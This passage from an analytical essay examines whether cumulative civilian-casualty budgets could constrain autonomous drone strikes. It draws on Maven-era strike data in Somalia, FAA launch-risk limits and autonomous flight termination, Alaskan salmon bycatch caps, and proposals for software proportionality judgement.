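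McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) studied six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council and concluded in *Speed, Scale and Disregard* that AI can generate targets faster than people can validate them.

### The Airwars study of AI-supported targeting in Somalia

Maven had been in use for years before Minab. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two of the men in the vehicle. A third, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that he and his friends were civilians harmed by mistake.

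Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars compared the strikes it had recorded there in the two years before and the two years after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the figures, and the deaths per strike in the table are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
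|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the faster pace accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

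The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either change. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without it. The Intercept (2020) also reported that President Trump loosened the rules for parts of Somalia in March 2017 by removing Obama's near-certainty standard. The looser rules therefore covered the last nine months of the "before" period as well as the period after Maven arrived. A source in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* said that strikes in Africa had to pass fewer checks than those in Afghanistan, and that the standard in Somalia seemed to be "all over the place".

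Maven may still have contributed, for example by helping the military find more targets. Shabibi's more cautious claim, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, is easier to defend. A stronger test would need the Pentagon's records of which strikes used Maven and the casualty estimate for each.

Official counts would have helped little. In 2019 US Africa Command said that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The next month, after a year of denials, it admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed civilians. By 2025 the US had confirmed 5 civilian deaths since 2007, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167.

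Some of that difference reflects real uncertainty about who killed whom. At least 21 people reportedly died near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025, during US airstrikes and a ground operation. Airwars found that some sources blamed the airstrikes and others blamed US-trained Somali troops or clan militias. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that Africa Command concluded the evidence did not meet its standard for accepting responsibility, and did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. An order for such a joint operation would have to state whose budget a death counts against while its cause is in dispute.

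## Casualty-risk limits enforced on board rockets

US space launches must meet a numerical limit on expected casualties, and a growing number of rockets carry a computer that can end the flight to keep the risk within that limit. Analysts, not the computer, estimate casualties before launch and turn the result into boundaries that the computer can check in a fraction of a second.

### The limit on expected casualties

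The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, and eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* gives its rule as it stood in August 2026. An operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 × 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand. That figure covers falling debris, toxic gases and distant blast effects together. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites have separate limits. In addition, no member of the public may face a risk above one in a million from a single launch. Without this individual limit, an operator could place the whole permitted risk on one person, who would then face a hundred times the risk the individual limit allows.

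The expected number of casualties is an average over all possible outcomes. Analysts multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, then add the results. The table reworks an example from the Range Commanders Council, which brings together the US military's test ranges. The example, from the supplement to the council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020), uses a hypothetical rocket that fails in 5 per cent of launches, nearly always without hurting anyone.

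| Outcome | Times per million launches | Casualties each time | Casualties per million launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that harms nobody | 49,987.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Failure B | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Failure C | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Failure D | 0.5 | 32 | 16 |
| Failure E | 0.1 | 40 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 62 |

The launch meets the limit, with 62 expected casualties per million launches against a permitted 100. But this average doesn't show how bad a single accident could be. A rocket whose only dangerous failure happened once in a million launches and injured 62 people would have the same average.

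The FAA therefore also considers the harm a failure would cause. Outside the areas it controls, the operator must be able to abort the flight, show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, or satisfy the FAA that the rocket is reliable enough. In the example, the average failure would cause 0.000062 ÷ 0.05, or about 0.0012, expected casualties, so the operator probably could not use the second option. Alongside a casualty budget, a limit for each strike would similarly restrict the harm any one strike could cause.

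The river valley budget of 20 would cover 200,000 launches at the FAA's limit. The gap is this large because a launch operator expects to hurt nobody, while the valley's commander has accepted that strikes may hurt people. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), the current edition of the main standard, tells range commanders never to regard injuries as routine or permissible, and to read "acceptable" risk as "tolerable" risk.

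### From a casualty limit to a boundary

The analysis starts with the people who could be hit. The version of the rule on eCFR requires analysts to establish where people will be at the time of launch and how many will be in buildings or vehicles. Analysts use the record of earlier flights to estimate how often the rocket fails and in which phase of flight. They then simulate the paths a failing rocket could take, the pieces it would break into and where those pieces would land.

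Next they draw flight safety limits, the boundaries at which the abort system must end the flight, and recalculate the casualties assuming it does. They also have to allow for the chance that the system fails. If the total is still too high, they can move the boundaries, change the route or clear people out of an area, then repeat the calculation.

In an example with invented figures, a rocket climbs over the sea past a coastal town. A computer keeps calculating where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped, and after a malfunction that point starts moving towards the town at 2 kilometres a second. If the abort system takes 1.5 seconds to act and debris can drift another 4 kilometres, the boundary that triggers an abort must be at least 2 × 1.5 + 4 = 7 kilometres from the town to keep all the debris out. A closer boundary might still satisfy the casualty limit, since the limit allows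 a small risk. If the boundary were much farther out, the abort system could destroy rockets that had drifted only slightly and would have reached orbit.

NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) examines the only autonomous system that the US Space Force had approved at the time. The software has a core program that applies the rules, a "wrapper" that connects the program to a particular rocket, and a mission data load, the file with that flight's boundaries and rules. In the valley, the core program would correspond to the checker and the mission data load to the authorization token. On a military range, the commander or another designated authority must approve the mission rules before the flight.

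The onboard computer tests the rocket's position, speed and time without accounting for where people are. It would not respond if thousands of people gathered on a beach after lift-off, and it would still destroy a rocket that crossed a boundary near an evacuated town. Analysts assess the risk to people with a casualty model, which they run days or months before launch, when an official can question assumptions such as a 5 per cent failure rate. The countdown is the last chance to update the model. The operator must survey the hazard areas well enough to verify the model's assumptions, and may not launch until every condition for flight is met.

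This division of labour predates the onboard computer. Human safety officers used to watch the rocket's track and send the destruct command by radio, following written rules. *Autonomous Flight Safety System (AFSS)* (Simpson, Bull and Zoerner, 2007) described a NASA prototype that took its position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors and applied rules developed by the local range safety authorities. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, NASA modelled the software's rule types on the ones those officers used. Engineers were therefore automating a decision that people had already expressed as geometric rules, which military officers have not done for proportionality.

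The FAA also requires an abort when the tracking data become invalid and the rocket could still cross a boundary. A missing casualty estimate could likewise be a reason not to strike.

### Who does the calculation, and how large the errors are

The launch operator usually does the casualty calculation, although it has a commercial interest in flying. The FAA's rule offsets this by requiring operators to submit their methods and assumptions, justify each assumption, and list how much of the risk falls on each of the ten most exposed population centres. Operators must also appoint a safety official who monitors the operation independently and reports directly to the mission director, who must address every concern the official raises. Nobody may approve their own work on safety software, and a separate team must test the most critical parts.

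The calculation can still be badly wrong. The Range Commanders Council acknowledges that the 90 per cent confidence bounds on a launch's risk can span several orders of magnitude. If the calculated risk is 62 in a million, the true figure might be 6 or 600 in a million. The council's rule of thumb is that analysts may ignore the uncertainty if the calculated risk is below one-third of the limit. Above that, they should calculate the uncertainty and account for it before deciding whether the launch meets the limit. The rocket in the table, at 62 per cent of the limit, would need this extra work.

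A casualty budget could use this rule. If 20 casualties remained in the valley's budget, a strike with an estimate of 4 would be allowed on that figure alone, while a strike with an estimate of 9 would also need a range. But a threefold margin gives little protection if an estimate is off by a factor of a hundred.

In its 2020 supplement, the Range Commanders Council advises analysts against making every input pessimistic, because cautious assumptions compound and the decision-maker can no longer tell how large the risk is. The Council prefers a best estimate with the uncertainty stated beside it. The FAA is somewhat more cautious and requires results that either match earlier accidents and tests or overstate the risk relative to them.

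After each flight, the operator has to compare the data with the assumptions in its analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the rocket flies again. This reconciliation corrects the model instead of a running total. It works because engineers can measure many of the model's inputs, such as how often engines fail. But they can hardly ever check the casualty figure itself. A range that accepted 30 launches a year at the limit would expect one casualty in about 330 years, so a tenfold error could go unnoticed for decades. Air strikes cause enough casualties to test the estimates, but nobody has systematically made the comparison.

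Where a failure could do the most harm, the abort equipment must have a design reliability of 0.999, shown with 95 per cent confidence. Proving this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so operators must also rely on design analysis. The FAA sets no comparable figure for the casualty model.

The limits can be revised. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA on its launch rules, has recommended that the agency review the risk criteria and redefine the protection against high-consequence events. On military ranges, a commander may also accept a risk above the limit if the mission and the national need justify it. The commander must understand what the extra risk will gain and record the decision in a waiver, preferably before the flight. This makes the limit more like the old US cut-off value than a hard limit. Once the rocket is in the air, however,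 the boundaries apply without this discretion.

### The annual limit on military ranges

The FAA's limits apply to each launch separately, and a rocket that returns from orbit has a second limit of the same size for its re-entry. The Range Commanders Council also recommends an annual limit of 0.003 expected casualties among the public, which is equivalent to 30 launches at the single-mission limit.

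Ranges review this cumulative limit on expected casualties periodically instead of keeping a running balance. Under the 2020 supplement, a range adds up the risks it accepted for its missions and works out the annual average. If the average is too high, or looks likely to become so, the range should tighten its policy for future missions, but the procedure does not stop the thirty-first launch. The annual limit is also weaker than the limit for each mission, because the council words it as a "should" requirement, and under the council's definitions a range can exceed such a requirement without a waiver.

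A range may manage risk by the annual total alone only if its operations are frequent and each carries about a hundredth of the usual permitted risk. For riskier operations, the council wants a decision on each mission, because commanders weigh each flight's risk against its importance. The same argument supports deciding mission by mission under a casualty budget.

The way launch ranges count risk is still useful for strikes. Ranges add up the risks they accepted, so a launch that harmed nobody counts in full, because a good outcome does not prove that the risk was small. If the valley's drones struck a house with a casualty estimate of 4 and the residents happened to be out, refunding the 4 would allow another strike with the same risk.

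### How much of the method would work for strikes

Launch analysts know the launch site and the rocket's planned route well in advance, and can close roads and warn ships. Nobody downrange is trying to defeat the abort system. In the valley, families move between houses without telling anyone, and launcher crews have a strong incentive to learn where the drones may not fire. If a crew parks a launcher inside a fixed boundary around a village, the boundary protects the launcher as well as the residents. The drones also choose their targets in flight, whereas a rocket's planned path is fixed before lift-off.

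Ending the flight is usually the safe choice for a rocket without a crew. NASA notes that designers of these systems generally prefer destroying a rocket unnecessarily to failing to destroy one when they should, and that a single unrecoverable fault in the system can be enough to trigger destruction. With astronauts on board, the system must tolerate any single fault without destroying the rocket, and may have to delay destruction while the crew escapes. Even without a crew, falling debris can harm people, so the FAA requires operators to avoid boundaries that would make an abort more dangerous to the public than continued flight.

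A drone that does not fire scatters no debris, so its safe state is simpler than a rocket's. But the launcher it was targeting may then fire on a city, or soldiers under attack may lose their only support. A wrongful stop can therefore kill people, as it can with a crewed rocket. The drone's designers could not treat every fault as a reason to stop without deciding who would bear the consequences.

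The practice of calculating casualties first and giving the machine something simpler to check does carry over. Suppose each of the eight drones carries one missile, and analysts have estimated the casualties at every known launcher site. Headquarters could load only the sites with an estimate of 2 or less. The estimates for eight strikes would then add up to at most 16, so the force would stay within its budget of 20 without keeping a running total, even if the drones lost contact with one another. The force would lose some flexibility, because no drone could attack a site with an estimate of 3, even if that were the only strike of the mission.

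## Bycatch caps in fisheries and reporting when a harm limit runs low

No public data show how military casualty estimates change as a cumulative limit runs out. The nearest evidence comes from fisheries where boats must stop fishing once their accidental catch of a protected species, called bycatch, reaches a cap. The comparison covers only who does the counting, how fast they do it, and what happens to the count when little of the cap remains. It does not imply that the deaths are morally equivalent.

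### The Chinook salmon cap in the Bering Sea

Trawlers in the Bering Sea catch pollock, the whitefish in many fish sticks, in huge nets that also bring up Chinook salmon. Crews are not allowed to sell the salmon, which is a staple food for communities on western Alaska's rivers.

Reaching the early limits on Chinook salmon bycatch only closed certain areas to trawlers, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska; Chinook Salmon Bycatch Management* (2010). The agency set the limit at 48,000 fish in 1995 and cut it to 29,000 in 2000. It later exempted boats from the closures if they warned each other about salmon hotspots, and in 2007 the fleet caught about 122,000 Chinook, a record. The agency concluded that its measures set no effective upper limit and replaced them with a cap that can stop a group of boats from fishing for pollock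 at all.

The catch had already dropped to 20,559 in 2008 and 12,414 in 2009, before the new cap existed, and the agency did not know why. Low catches since then are therefore weak evidence that the cap works.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited species bycatch management* currently caps bycatch at 60,000 Chinook in a normal year and 45,000 in a year when few Chinook return to western Alaska. These caps fall to 47,591 and 33,318 if the boats have no approved plan for avoiding salmon or a group has a poor record. The State of Alaska, not the fleet, estimates the number of Chinook used to decide whether the normal or low-return cap applies. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2026) set the 2026 cap at 45,000 and divided it among four groups by season.

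| Group | Limit, January–June | Limit, June–November | Performance threshold for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory trawlers and the boats that supply them | 10,363 | 2,415 | 9,462 |
| Boats that deliver to motherships (floating processors) | 2,520 | 987 | 2,599 |
| Boats that deliver to plants on shore | 15,687 | 9,355 | 18,525 |
| Organizations representing western Alaskan communities | 2,930 | 743 | 2,732 |
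| Total | 31,500 | 13,500 | 33,318 |

The agency splits the shore-based share among cooperatives and the community share among six organizations. The avoidance plans then give each boat its own salmon bycatch allowance at the start of a season.

The thresholds in the last column keep the groups from treating the cap as an allowance. A group that exceeds its threshold in any three of seven consecutive years moves permanently to the lower cap, so it can use its full share in one bad year but not routinely. No group had failed this test by 2026. The plans must also reward boats that avoid salmon or penalize those that don't, even in years when the catch is far below the cap. No equivalent rules were reported for Israel's daily limit of 500, which is partly why Schmitt could worry that officers would read it as a quota.

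Groups under the same cap may transfer unused salmon allowance to one another within a season. They cannot borrow from the next season, although any allowance left over in June carries forward. Suppose a cooperative has an allowance of 500 salmon left and its boats come back with 560. It may obtain 60 from another group to cover the excess, provided the trips had ended or were already under way when it passed its limit. The transfer does not let its boats start another pollock trip that season, whereas a commander who telephoned for a higher cut-off value got permission for the next strike.

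### Counting every salmon

The crew sorts the salmon from the catch, and an observer who does not work for the boat verifies the count. On factory trawlers and motherships, the salmon from each haul go into a container in the observer's view. If the container fills, sorting stops until the observer has counted the fish. Cameras cover every place where the crew could sort salmon, and the observer can replay the footage. Boats that deliver to shore must keep every salmon on board until they reach the plant, where an observer checks the number.

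The 2010 rule put observers on all boats in this fishery. Until then, many smaller boats had carried one only 30 per cent of the time. During the public consultation, one commenter passed on claims from more than a dozen crew members that boats had under-reported salmon by an average of 40 per cent over the previous decade, which would mean 60 reported for every 100 caught. Nobody appears to have verified the claims. The agency's reply pointed to the new observers and the full count, without accepting or disputing the figure.

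The agency acknowledged that a crew might still have a small opportunity to remove salmon while emptying a net, though this would be illegal. It also let a boat leave on its next trip before anyone had finished counting the salmon from the last one, so the running total can lag behind the catch.

### What boats do as a cap runs low

The Bering Sea fleet has rarely come near its cap. Over the past ten years it has caught an average of about 18,000 Chinook a year, or 40 per cent of the 2026 cap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The fish behind America's fish sticks is fueling a fight over trawling* (2026). The best-documented cap therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a limit runs low.

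Captains do move to cleaner grounds. One told a reporter that he had burned nearly 3,000 gallons of fuel looking for waters with fewer salmon, and that he could have filled his boat in half a day if he had stayed where he was. He was not close to a cap at the time. His boat was catching chum, a different species of salmon, and mandatory fleet-wide caps on chum do not start until 2028. The incentive plans may explain his choice, or he may have taken more care because a journalist was on board.

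A bycatch cap ran out in the Central Gulf of Alaska in September 2024. The pollock fleet shares a limit of 18,316 Chinook salmon, which is not divided among boats. Two of the 19 trawlers caught about 2,000 Chinook in one day. Observers on the two boats counted them all, and the estimate for the whole fleet was extrapolated from such counts, according to KMXT's *Pollock fishery shut down early after unprecedented salmon bycatch* (2024). The Cordova Times (2024) gives that estimate as 19,665, which is 1,349 over the limit. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2024) closed the fishery for the rest of the year.

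The other 17 boats bore most of the loss. Herz (2024) reported in *Two Kodiak trawlers caught 2,000 king salmon* that the fleet had caught just over a quarter of its seasonal pollock quota when the fishery closed. *Chinook Bycatch Shutters Central Gulf of Alaska Whitefish Fishery*, in Fishermen's News, puts the uncaught pollock at about 50,000 tons.

A shared cap gives crews a reason to hide a bad haul and to race, because a boat that slows down to avoid salmon leaves more of the cap for its rivals. In the reported accounts, the two boats instead stopped fishing and alerted the others, and the whole fleet stood down to wait for the data. Much of this account comes from Julie Bonney, who runs an industry group, but federal officials also said that, on the information they had, the boats had followed the rules.

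This is a single case, and the observers on board would have made a cover-up difficult. It is still evidence against assuming that people always conceal harm when reporting it would make them lose the rest of their budget. It better fits the narrower claim that people tend to report harm honestly when someone else is also counting it.

### Observer effects in New England

Boats that fish for cod, haddock and flounder off New England have carried far fewer observers. The Conservation Law Foundation (2017), an environmental group, told a court that the government could pay for observers on only 14 per cent of trips the year before. *NOAA Report* (2018), by the environmental group EDF, put the figure at 6 or 7 per cent, against a target of 15. Managers estimate discards, the fish thrown back at sea, largely from trips with observers aboard.

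The estimate is wrong if crews fish differently when someone is watching, which researchers call an observer effect. Suppose a fleet makes 100 trips and observers join 14 of them. Boats discard 50 kilograms on each observed trip and 150 on each of the others. Managers who apply the observed rate to the whole fleet get 5,000 kilograms, little more than a third of the true total of 13,600, even though the observers counted correctly.

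Observed and unobserved trips may also differ because of how observers are assigned, which researchers call a deployment effect. If observers more often join large boats or summer trips, the two groups would differ even if no captain behaved differently with an observer aboard.

One method avoids this problem by comparing consecutive trips by the same boat. Researchers measure how much trip length or catch differs between an observed trip and the unobserved one next to it. They then compare that with the difference between two consecutive unobserved trips, which shows how much a boat's trips vary anyway. In simulations, this method could detect smaller effects than the alternatives could, but it became unreliable once observers covered more than about 60 per cent of trips, missing real effects and finding false ones. A statistical model of all trips at once was less affected by changes in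 coverage but could not reliably detect a small bias, so a finding of no difference from that model is weak evidence that crews behave the same way unobserved.

Different tests can give conflicting results for the same New England data, so no single percentage describes the size of the effect. The New England Fishery Management Council had a panel of scientists review several analyses of the effect in 2019.

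One of those analyses modelled the incentive to discard fish. If cod sells for $2 a pound and the quota needed to land it costs $3, the crew loses a dollar a pound by bringing it ashore, and loses more if quota becomes more expensive as the season's supply runs short. The crew can avoid the quota cost by throwing the fish overboard unrecorded. It can also record the fish as another species, or as coming from an area with quota to spare, much as an analyst could use less of a casualty budget by relabelling civilians as fighters.

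Some owners have falsified their records. The Conservation Law Foundation argued in its statement that false catch reports by a fleet owner named Rafael had damaged the whole regulatory system. The foundation had reason to stress that damage because it was asking the court to recognize it. But a few boats can badly distort the figures for some fish stocks, even when most crews report accurately.

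This evidence does not show that reporting gets worse as a limit approaches. A gap between observed and unobserved trips shows that observation matters at any point in the season. To test the effect of scarcity, researchers would have to check whether the gap widens as the remaining quota shrinks. Where observers count everything, a falling count near the cap would probably mean that boats were avoiding the species. Neither Alaskan fishery provides a test of scarcity, because the Bering Sea fleet stays well below its cap and the Gulf closure is a single event.

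### Using the same accounting for strikes

The Bering Sea crews do much of the counting themselves, and this is acceptable because an observer checks the result. A drone unit could likewise supply information for its own casualty estimates if analysts outside its chain of command verified the estimates. Those analysts would need direct access to the sensor data, as the observer has to the salmon container, because with only the unit's summary they could do little more than check its arithmetic.

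Checking a sample of strikes would take less work than checking them all, but it carries the risk seen in New England. A unit that knew which strikes analysts would review could take more care over those and less over the rest. Choosing the sample after the strikes would reduce that risk, provided the unit had to preserve the evidence from all of them. In a mission of a dozen strikes, analysts could probably check every one.

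Dividing the cap among the boats would have changed the outcome in the Gulf. An equal split would have given each boat 964 Chinook. The two unlucky boats would have used up roughly their whole shares, and the other 17 could have kept fishing with what remained of theirs. With small shares, one bad haul can end a boat's season, and the Bering Sea rules reduce this risk by allowing transfers. Drones that divided a casualty budget would need a working communications link to transfer shares.

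In February 2026 the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *C-2 Bering Sea chum salmon bycatch* (2026) extended the approach to chum salmon, setting a cap of 45,000 western Alaskan chum, again divided among four groups that may transfer their shares. One council member, who thought the number too high and voted against the cap, called it "a license to kill 45,000 Western Alaska chum", according to KTOO's *With Western Alaska salmon runs weak, managers set limits* (2026). A casualty budget of 20 would draw the same complaint, much more strongly.

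The chum cap also requires managers to know where the fish came from as well as how many there are, because most of the chum that trawlers catch come from Asian hatcheries and do not count toward the cap. Managers can sample the catch to find out, but investigators trying to establish whether a dead man was a fighter or a civilian often have neither his body nor a witness.

The largest difference is how well observers can see the harm. A salmon lies on the deck, where someone can count and weigh it within hours, but people killed by a strike may lie under rubble that nobody searches. The fishery subtracts a count made after the harm from its cap. A casualty budget would have to rely on a forecast instead, and in many cases nobody would ever replace that forecast with a count.

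## Proposals to have software judge proportionality

The checker in the river valley would compare a casualty estimate with a number that the commander had chosen. The proportionality rule requires weighing the deaths against the value of destroying the launcher, which the checker would not do. Three proposals would have software do some or all of that weighing. All three rely on limits or ratings that people supply in advance, and none keeps a running total of harm.

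### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took the name of his "ethical governor" from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. With US Army funding, he and two colleagues had built a prototype in a simulator by 2009. The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it can turn a proposed attack into no attack. It runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force and somebody has accepted responsibility for it. For each proposed attack, it then works through five steps:

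1. It checks whether the robot is certain enough about what the target is. Planners set the required certainty before the mission.
2. It tests every active prohibition from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single match, such as a target near a cultural landmark, blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an order that obliges the robot to attack. Without one, the robot holds fire even if nothing forbids the attack.
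4. It takes the most effective weapon, tries each release position from which that weapon would destroy the target, and keeps the permitted position with the lowest estimated harm.
5. If that harm is too high for the military necessity of the target, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the robot does not fire.

In one simulated scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because of the site. In another, the drone found a convoy near civilian buildings, and the governor searched for a weapon and release position that would limit the damage. The design assumes that robots will be able to tell fighters from civilians and state how certain they are, so these scenarios tested the rules but not that ability.

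The hardest question, in the fifth step, is how much harm counts as "too high". Arkin later proposed a table of five rows and four columns for matching harm to necessity, but somebody still has to fill it in. The order of the search matters too. Suppose a missile would cause an estimated 4 casualties, a gun could destroy the same launcher with an estimated 1, and the acceptable level is 5. In the search Arkin's team outlined, the software stops at the missile if it ranks the missile as more effective. The duty to minimise civilian harm would favour the gun if it were reliable enough, and the gun would also use less of a casualty budget.

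The governor assesses each attack separately, so it would need to keep a running balance to enforce a budget. The governor also isn't a hard limit. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that an operator could override the robot's refusal to attack, but only if two people signed off.

### The COINE framework

For COINE, a 2022 workshop on norms and ethics for software agents, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outlined a system that would take over all of a commander's targeting functions. They wrote three legal rules as formulas. If *H* is the expected civilian harm and *A* the expected military advantage, the rules are roughly:

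- **Choice of target:** if two targets offer about the same *A*, select the one with the lower *H*.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is legal if *H* ÷ *A* is no greater than *p*, the point at which harm becomes excessive.
- **Harm minimization:** select the attack with the lowest *H* ÷ *A*.

The table applies the second and third rules to three possible attacks, with invented scores and *p* set at 0.5.

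| Attack | *H* | *A* | *H* ÷ *A* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large missile at a loaded launcher | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | Legal and selected |
| Small missile at the same launcher | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Legal |
| Large missile at an abandoned launcher | 4 | 1 | 4 | Illegal |

Unlike a fixed casualty limit, the ratio distinguishes between the two attacks with 4 expected casualties. But the minimization rule also selects the large missile over the small one, even though the small one would harm three fewer people. Kwik and colleagues accept such results because the law does not require commanders to take a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. A harmless attack on a worthless truck would have a ratio of zero and be selected over all three, so a separate module has to filter out attacks that don't serve the commander's goals.

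The formulas leave most of the difficult work to other modules, which have to list the possible attacks and predict and score their results. To produce the scores, people would rate a large set of possible results for military advantage, civilian life and other values, and a machine-learning model would be trained to predict their ratings. There is no formula for distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians, and Kwik and colleagues concede that this may still be very hard for software.

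The value of *p* is meaningful only relative to those ratings. If the raters doubled the military value of every target, the test would allow twice as much civilian harm. The framework runs the legal tests as explicit rules so that people can inspect them, but neural networks may do the predicting and scoring. An inspector could confirm that 0.4 is below 0.5 without learning whether the launcher's rating of 10 was justified.

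This was a position paper and included no technical test of the system. The system's designers expected armed forces to add their own policy requirements to the legal ones, and a casualty budget could be one of these.

### Zając's division of the test

Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, gives software a smaller role. He divides the proportionality test into an estimate of civilian harm, an assessment of military advantage and a judgement of whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do these tasks, since commanders already rely on analysts for the harm estimate. He argues that software could estimate the harm at least as well as human analysts, because predicting the effects of an explosion is a matter of physics. The other two tasks need human understanding, but people can sometimes do them hours or days before the strike.

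This leads to three ways of using autonomous weapons. A commander can send them where there are no civilians, which covers most naval and almost all air combat. For a particular target, such as a railway junction, the commander can decide in advance how much harm would be excessive, and the weapon compares its estimate with that figure. For common military equipment, the commander can set a limit for a whole class of target. Every few days, for instance, staff would decide how many civilian deaths destroying a tank in one sector could justify.

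These judgements go out of date at different speeds. Zając expects a rail link to matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building that is key to the enemy's defences may lose that importance within an hour. He thinks price tags would make autonomous weapons more cautious than human crews, because they would reflect only the general value of destroying a tank. A human crew might see that a particular tank was blocking the road for an offensive and accept more harm to destroy it.

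The claim about physics is sound for blast and fragments, but many of the errors in Mosul and Minab were about who was inside a building. Zając also addresses indirect harm, such as deaths after a strike cuts off a city's electricity. He would have staff load the locations of essential infrastructure into the weapon, but the locations of people who move between houses are harder to record.

His argument also applies to estimates made when a budget is running low. A pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may lower the casualty estimate to fit under the limit, perhaps unconsciously. Software has no such motive, although Zając does not claim that it would be free of bias in general. A unit with little budget left could still influence the result through the information it gave the software, for example by listing a house as empty.

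### Whether a number can express proportionality

Suppose the valley's drones find two launchers of the same model, and a strike on either is expected to cause four casualties. One launcher is loaded and aimed at a crowded town. The other has no rockets left, and its crew has abandoned it. Four expected casualties may be lawful for the first strike but would almost certainly be excessive for the second. A limit of 5 permits both strikes, and a limit of 3 blocks both. Assigning a fixed casualty allowance to launchers as a class has the same defect, because it would be the same for both.

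Zając would have commanders allow for the chance that the weapon fails to recognize abandoned equipment, and points out that human crews make this mistake too. But a commander who lowered the limit on collateral damage for that reason would also lower it for a loaded launcher.

Civilian deaths are easiest to weigh numerically against military advantage when the advantage is also measured in lives. Zając takes an example from Gary Solis, a scholar of the law of war. An American captain, under fire and with two wounded men, tried other ways to drive the people out of a building, then fired missiles at it. He knew a mother and child were inside, and both died. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a country should weigh the lives of its soldiers and of enemy civilians roughly equally. On that view, the captain's choice might be acceptable if his men would otherwise have died, but not if six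 civilians had been inside. Commanders can seldom say how many lives a strike will save, so this comparison can't be made for most targets.

Wright, who had asked the panel of military lawyers what "excessive" meant, later proposed grading both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Under this scheme, moderate harm for a moderate advantage would be proportionate, though he advised against such attacks in counterinsurgency. Categories avoid false precision, but as Zając notes, officers would then have to argue about what "moderate" means.

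One critic of price tags, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, warns that they would reduce proportionality to a merely quantitative exercise. Zając replies that reasonable people would usually agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one is not. If nobody could make even such rough judgements, commanders and courts could not apply the rule at all. That is a good answer to the claim that numbers are irrelevant, but a casualty limit has to fall somewhere in the very wide range between 1 and 100.

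A cap is easier to defend as a policy limit applied alongside the legal test of proportionality than as an expression of that test. Zając suggests that rules of engagement could contain an upper bound on collateral damage, which commanders would revise as events changed. A strike would then need both a person's judgement that the harm was not excessive and a checker's confirmation that it was under the cap. The cap might prevent a strike on the loaded launcher, and the person's judgement would prevent one on the abandoned launcher.

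This defence works only if somebody makes the separate judgement. If the drone has lost contact and nobody has assessed the launcher it has found, the ceiling is the only test applied.

### One budget for many attacks

The legal rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately, so a cumulative budget, which limits the total across attacks, has no direct basis in the law.

Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that commanders should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, even when it consists of several strikes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* accepts this only if the attack is a finite event with defined limits. For example, strikes on several radars may belong to one attack on an air-defence system, and a commander may then assess the advantage of each strike in the light of that attack.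 The commander must assess the advantage of unconnected strikes separately.

The valley's launchers might form a single battery, or they might belong to groups that have never worked together. Unrelated strikes do not become a single attack just because they happen within the same two days and count against the same budget. If the strikes do form one attack, a commander who counts the advantage of the whole attack should also consider its total harm. A running total would help with that, but it would not show whether the harm was excessive.

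A budget can restrain a force even if the budget has no basis in the proportionality rule. It is particularly useful when people make judgements in advance for a whole class of target, because one mistake then affects every strike. Human crews who judged each target separately would also make mistakes, but probably not the same one every time. Suppose a commander sets a limit of 4 casualties per launcher when only 1 is defensible. Thirty strikes at that limit would have a combined estimate of 120 casualties. A budget of 20 would stop the strikes after five, even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

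The ICRC also recommends limiting an operation's duration, area and number of strikes. A casualty budget has a similar purpose, and it is more precise than a limit on strikes if the casualty estimates are good. If they are poor, it is less reliable, because a machine can count missiles more easily than people inside a building.

### Unspent budget read as permission

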